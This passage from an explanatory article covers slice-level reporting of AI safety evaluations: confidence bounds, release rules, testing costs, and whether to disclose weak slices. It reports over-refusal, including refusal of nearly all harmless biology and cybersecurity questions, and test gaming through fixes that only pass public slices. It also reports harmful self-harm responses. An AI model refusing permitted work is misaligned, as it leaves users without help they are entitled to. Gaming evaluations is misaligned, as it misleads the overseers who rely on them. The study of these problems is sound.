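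Each slice needs its own harmless requests on the same subject to measure over-refusal. In the invented table, self-harm has one of the two lowest failure rates but also the highest over-refusal rate, 6.0%. The model may be avoiding the subject, which would be bad for people who need to talk about it.

An average can hide over-refusal as well as unsafe responses. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused only 0.36% of harmless requests. On a separate test of social bias, the model correctly answered 72.1% of questions whose answers were in the text, down from 81.3% for Opus 4.7. In about 97% of its errors, it said it could not determine the answer. The drop was largest for questions about disability and nationality.

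The evaluator should also run the harmless requests on the product that people use. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. The questions were different, which might explain part of the gap. Anthropic also ran its test without its additional production safeguards, which block many requests on those subjects.

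### From the table to a release decision

A release rule states in advance what the developer will do with each possible result. For this table, a reasonable rule would be:

1. Release the model only if the upper bound in every slice is within its limit, and the upper bound on over-refusal is at most 5%.
2. If a slice's failure rate is over its limit, repair the model or add a safeguard, then test again on new cases.
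3. If only the upper bound is over the limit, run a larger test on new cases before deciding.
4. Until every slice passes, keep the previous model in service.

The invented assistant would not be released. Illegal drugs are over the limit, three slices are undecided, and self-harm also fails on over-refusal.

A good result elsewhere can't make up for any of these. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI systems that advise industrial plant operators. If a proposed action fails any of five mandatory checks, such as whether the adviser has the authority to recommend it, the action gets no overall score, because even a zero would place it on the same scale as acceptable actions. The benchmark also records every failed check, not just the first. The equivalent in a safety report is to list every slice that misses its limit, since a developer who hears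 only about drugs might fix that slice and assume the work is done.

A simpler rule would compare the measured failure rate with the limit and ignore the upper bound. On the invented data, five of the six slices would pass under this rule, but only fraud and weapons pass under the stricter rule, which uses the upper bound. Self-harm and weapons have the same failure rate and limit, but weapons had more than twice as many cases, so its upper bound is lower. If the true rate for self-harm is what the table shows, a new test with 1,400 cases would have about a 60% chance of passing.

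Both rules misclassify some slices. The next table shows how often a slice with a 1% limit would pass at different true failure rates, assuming a perfect grader. With 300 cases, the simpler rule allows three failures and the stricter one allows none. With 1,050 cases, the simpler rule allows ten and the stricter one allows five.

| True failure rate | Rate within limit, 300 cases | Upper bound within limit, 300 cases | Rate within limit, 1,050 cases | Upper bound within limit, 1,050 cases |
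|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 93% | 22% | 98% | 57% |
| 1.5% | 34% | 1% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 2.0% | 15% | 0.2% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

In the top two rows, the slice is safe enough, so any pass rate below 100% means some false alarms. In the bottom two rows, the slice is not safe enough, so the pass rate is the percentage of failures missed. With 300 cases, the simpler rule misses a slice with a true rate of 1.5% about a third of the time. The stricter rule almost never misses such a slice, but it rejects one with a true rate of half the limit 78% of the time. Adding cases reduces both kinds of mistake, so a developer who finds the stricter rule too harsh should add cases before loosening the rule.

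A third rule, releasing the new model unless the test finds a statistically significant decline, is much worse than the other two. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an upgrade that improved 31 of 32 slices but lowered the score on the other by slightly more than the permitted tolerance. With 512 examples per slice, this rule released the harmful upgrade in 99.7% of trials, compared with 41% for a rule based on the measured change and 2.6% for one that required a confidence bound to clear the tolerance.

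The third rule is easier to pass when there is less evidence, because a noisy test rarely finds anything significant. Correcting for the number of slices makes the rule even easier to pass, because it requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice. With a single slice, the same rule released the harmful upgrade 92.7% of the time.

Readers informally apply this rule when they take "within the margin of error" to mean "no worse". Anthropic used that phrase when Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time (± 6 points) in conversations about child safety, compared with 89% (± 5) for Mythos 5. Those margins are also consistent with a true decline of about 13 points.

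A developer who tests many candidate models and releases any that passes needs a further correction. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates whose declines were all slightly over the permitted limit. When each was tested separately at the 5% level, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The same correction applies when a developer tries many settings for a safety filter. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) chooses how uncertain a model may be before it withholds an answer. It divides the permitted error among all the thresholds it tries, and reports failure if none meets the target. A developer can avoid the correction by using separate data to choose one candidate and running the final test only on that candidate.

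Strict rules can reject models that are more accurate on average. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang, Wu and Qian proposed new models that averaged about 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old one. Their rule rejected all of them because each digit had only 35 to 37 test cases and the permitted decline was three points.

When a new model fails on one slice, such as requests about drugs, a developer could use a filter to send those requests to an older model that handles them better, rather than keep the old model everywhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes similar routing for most Claude applications, where queries that its cybersecurity safeguards flag go to Opus 4.8 and those that its biology safeguards flag go to Opus 5. If a developer adds such a filter, the evaluator would have to test the whole arrangement, because the new model would still answer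 any request the filter missed.

### Limits that vary with severity

The table allows a failure rate of 5% on fraud and 1% on weapons. With the weights above, 100,000 harmful requests would include 45,000 about medical advice and 500 about weapons, so the limits would permit 2,250 bad medical answers and five bad answers about weapons. A developer who finds five bad answers about weapons unacceptable should set a lower limit for weapons, preferably before seeing the results.

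The number of cases a slice needs is roughly inversely proportional to its limit, so lowering the limit quickly raises the cost. If specialists write weapons prompts for $100 each, the prompts cost about $105,000 for a 1% limit and over $1 million for a 0.1% limit.

Testing each layer of safeguards separately can take fewer requests than testing the whole product. If the model fails on 1% of weapons requests and a separate filter misses 5% of those failures, the product fails on 0.05%. But testers have to measure the filter's miss rate on requests that already got past the model. These may be unusually well disguised, and if the filter misses half of them, the product's failure rate is 0.5%.

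The acceptable rate of over-refusal can also vary. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, and it accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. That is a reasonable choice for a severe slice if the report shows how much harmless work the filters block.

### Three levels of adoption

The cost of worst-slice reporting depends on whether a developer publishes the breakdowns it already has, tests a few important slices more thoroughly, or establishes a bound for every harm category in every language.

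Claude Fable 5.2 currently costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If a request has 300 tokens, the response has 1,500 including the model's reasoning, and a grader at the same price reads 2,500 tokens and writes 400, one graded case costs about 10 cents. Anthropic's rate card lists half-price batch processing for Fable 5.1, and the same discount for Fable 5.2 would cut the cost to about 5 cents.

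The other prices are assumptions:

- Writing and checking a prompt costs $20, or $100 if it takes a specialist.
- A native speaker's check of a machine translation costs $5.
- A human review of a response costs $3, or $15 for a specialist.
- Preparing the published table takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour.

The developer starts with 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts in each of 16 categories, three of which need specialists. The prompts are already available in seven languages. To strengthen a slice, the developer increases it to 1,050 harmful prompts, which allows five failures under a 1% limit. At the second level, the developer does this in English for the three specialist categories and three weak ordinary ones. At the third, the developer does it for all 112 combinations of category and language, and adds 100 prompts written by native speakers for each category in each non-English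 language. The developer runs both the new model and a reference model, and people review 200 of the new model's responses per slice.

| | Publish existing breakdowns | Strengthen six slices | Bound every category in every language |
|---|---|---|---|
| New English prompts | none | 4,800 ($288,000) | 12,800 ($448,000) |
| Translations checked by native speakers | none | none | 76,800 ($384,000) |
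| Prompts written by native speakers | none | none | 9,600 ($336,000) |
| Graded model runs | none | 15,600 ($1,560) | 310,400 ($31,040) |
| Human reviews | none | 1,200 ($10,800) | 22,400 ($117,600) |
| Preparing the table | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $4,000 | about $304,000 | about $1.3 million |

These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since most of the prices are guesses. The proportions are more reliable. Model runs account for about 2% of the cost at the third level and less than 1% at the second, while most of the money goes to people who write and check prompts. Longer tests would not change these proportions much. At the same prices, a ten-turn conversation costs about $1.20, excluding the simulated user and the grader, so 1,050 of them would cost roughly $1,300.

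The developer can also reuse the prompts for its next model, which would then cost about $16,000 to test at the second level and $153,000 at the third. Machine grades can reduce the number of human reviews too, though Kim's formula implies that they do so mainly in weak slices.

A developer that already runs tests by category has little financial reason not to publish the breakdowns. The second level is probably the best value, because the money goes where failures are likely or would do the most damage. Paying four times as much for the third makes sense if the model has many users in all seven languages, or if the developer has reason to suspect that safeguards are uneven between them.

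### Publishing a weakness

A better reason for a developer to hesitate is that people could use the table to find where the model is easiest to misuse. How much it would help them depends on how detailed it is. If safeguards fail on 10% of requests for drug information, someone who tries ten different requests has about a 65% chance of getting an unsafe response, so publishing the rate for the whole category saves that person very little effort. But a report that safeguards on weapons fail 20% of the time in one particular language, and almost never in others, would save an attacker a long search.

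The risk of disclosing a weak slice also depends on who can use the model. When Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of prompts about illegal substances, only a limited group of partners had access to the model, for defensive cybersecurity work, so few drug users could have exploited the weakness.

For most categories, then, the developer can publish the full row at release. For weapons and similar harms, it could publish only the limit and whether the slice passed, and give the exact rate and the weak language to an outside auditor or a government institute. It could publish those details once the weakness is repaired. The delay should have a fixed end, or a developer could keep an embarrassing result secret by never finishing the repair. During the delay, companies that build on the model can't add a filter for the weakness because they don't know about it.

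### Hidden slices and narrow fixes

Once developers know the slices, they can train the model to pass them without making it safer on similar requests. They might do this without intending to cheat, by writing training examples that resemble the test.

The evaluator can detect this by keeping some prompts private. If a public drug slice improves from 10% to 2% but private prompts on the same subject improve only from 10% to 8%, the developer has mostly fixed the public prompts. The evaluator should also keep a few entire slices private, such as an unannounced subject or way of framing a request, and replace them regularly. Misra and colleagues recommend a similar division into public, held-out and adversarial cases for future versions of ADMITBench, although the current version has only public cases. At the second level, replacing a fifth of the added prompts each year would cost about $58,000.

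Private slices are harder for outsiders to check, so an independent organization should hold them if possible. The developer can still publish how many private slices it used and how many the model passed, and describe each slice after retiring it.

### Comparing results after the test changes

Replacing slices, prompts or graders makes results from different dates hard to compare. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview behaved appropriately in 94% of conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May, it reported 54% for the same model. Between the two reports, Anthropic replaced the grader and the model that plays the user, and revised some of the grading rules.

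On the same test, Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Mythos Preview, by an amount well within the margin of error. Without the rerun on Mythos Preview, a reader comparing the April result with Opus 4.8's 58% in May would have concluded that the newer model was far worse.

Rerunning old models is cheap compared with everything else. Even the full test at the third level costs about $16,000 per model in runs and machine grading. It makes sense to rerun at least the previous model and one older reference whenever the test changes, and to publish the old and new results for both. For a new slice, this also shows whether a weakness is new or just wasn't measured before. The developer has to keep the older models and their system prompts available for these reruns.

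### Do published weaknesses get fixed?

The best argument for publishing worst-slice results would be evidence that it leads developers to fix weak slices. There is little such evidence, and most of it comes from one company.

Anthropic said in April that it had added the illegal substances category to "drive and measure improvements". The gain of about 10 points between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 fits that aim and is probably too large to be due to chance. But it did not last, since illegal substances were again the main reason Fable 5.1 scored lower without a system prompt.

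More specific criticisms may have had a longer effect. In May, Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 4.8 had become more likely to suggest clinically contested substitutes for self-harm and to promise that crisis lines were completely confidential. In September, they reported that Mythos 5.1 suggested such substitutes less often than Mythos 5 and no longer made unconditional promises about confidentiality. They also found that Mythos 5.1 tended to describe self-harm as effective, a new problem that prompted the change to the claude.ai system prompt mentioned earlier.

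A similar example involves over-refusal. Outside testers published Fable 5's very high refusal rates on biology questions, and Anthropic has announced changes to the model's biology safeguards that substantially reduce false alarms. Neither source shows that the published figures prompted the change, and customer complaints may have mattered more.

In all these cases the company had measured the problem or heard about it privately, so it might have made the same repairs without publishing anything. To separate the effect of publishing a problem from the effect of knowing about it, several developers could measure all their slices, publish the results for a randomly chosen half, and see whether that half improved more by the next release. Nobody appears to have tried this. For now, the evidence supports measuring weak slices separately more strongly than it supports publishing them. The main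 reason to publish is that it helps people who have to choose a model or add their own safeguards.
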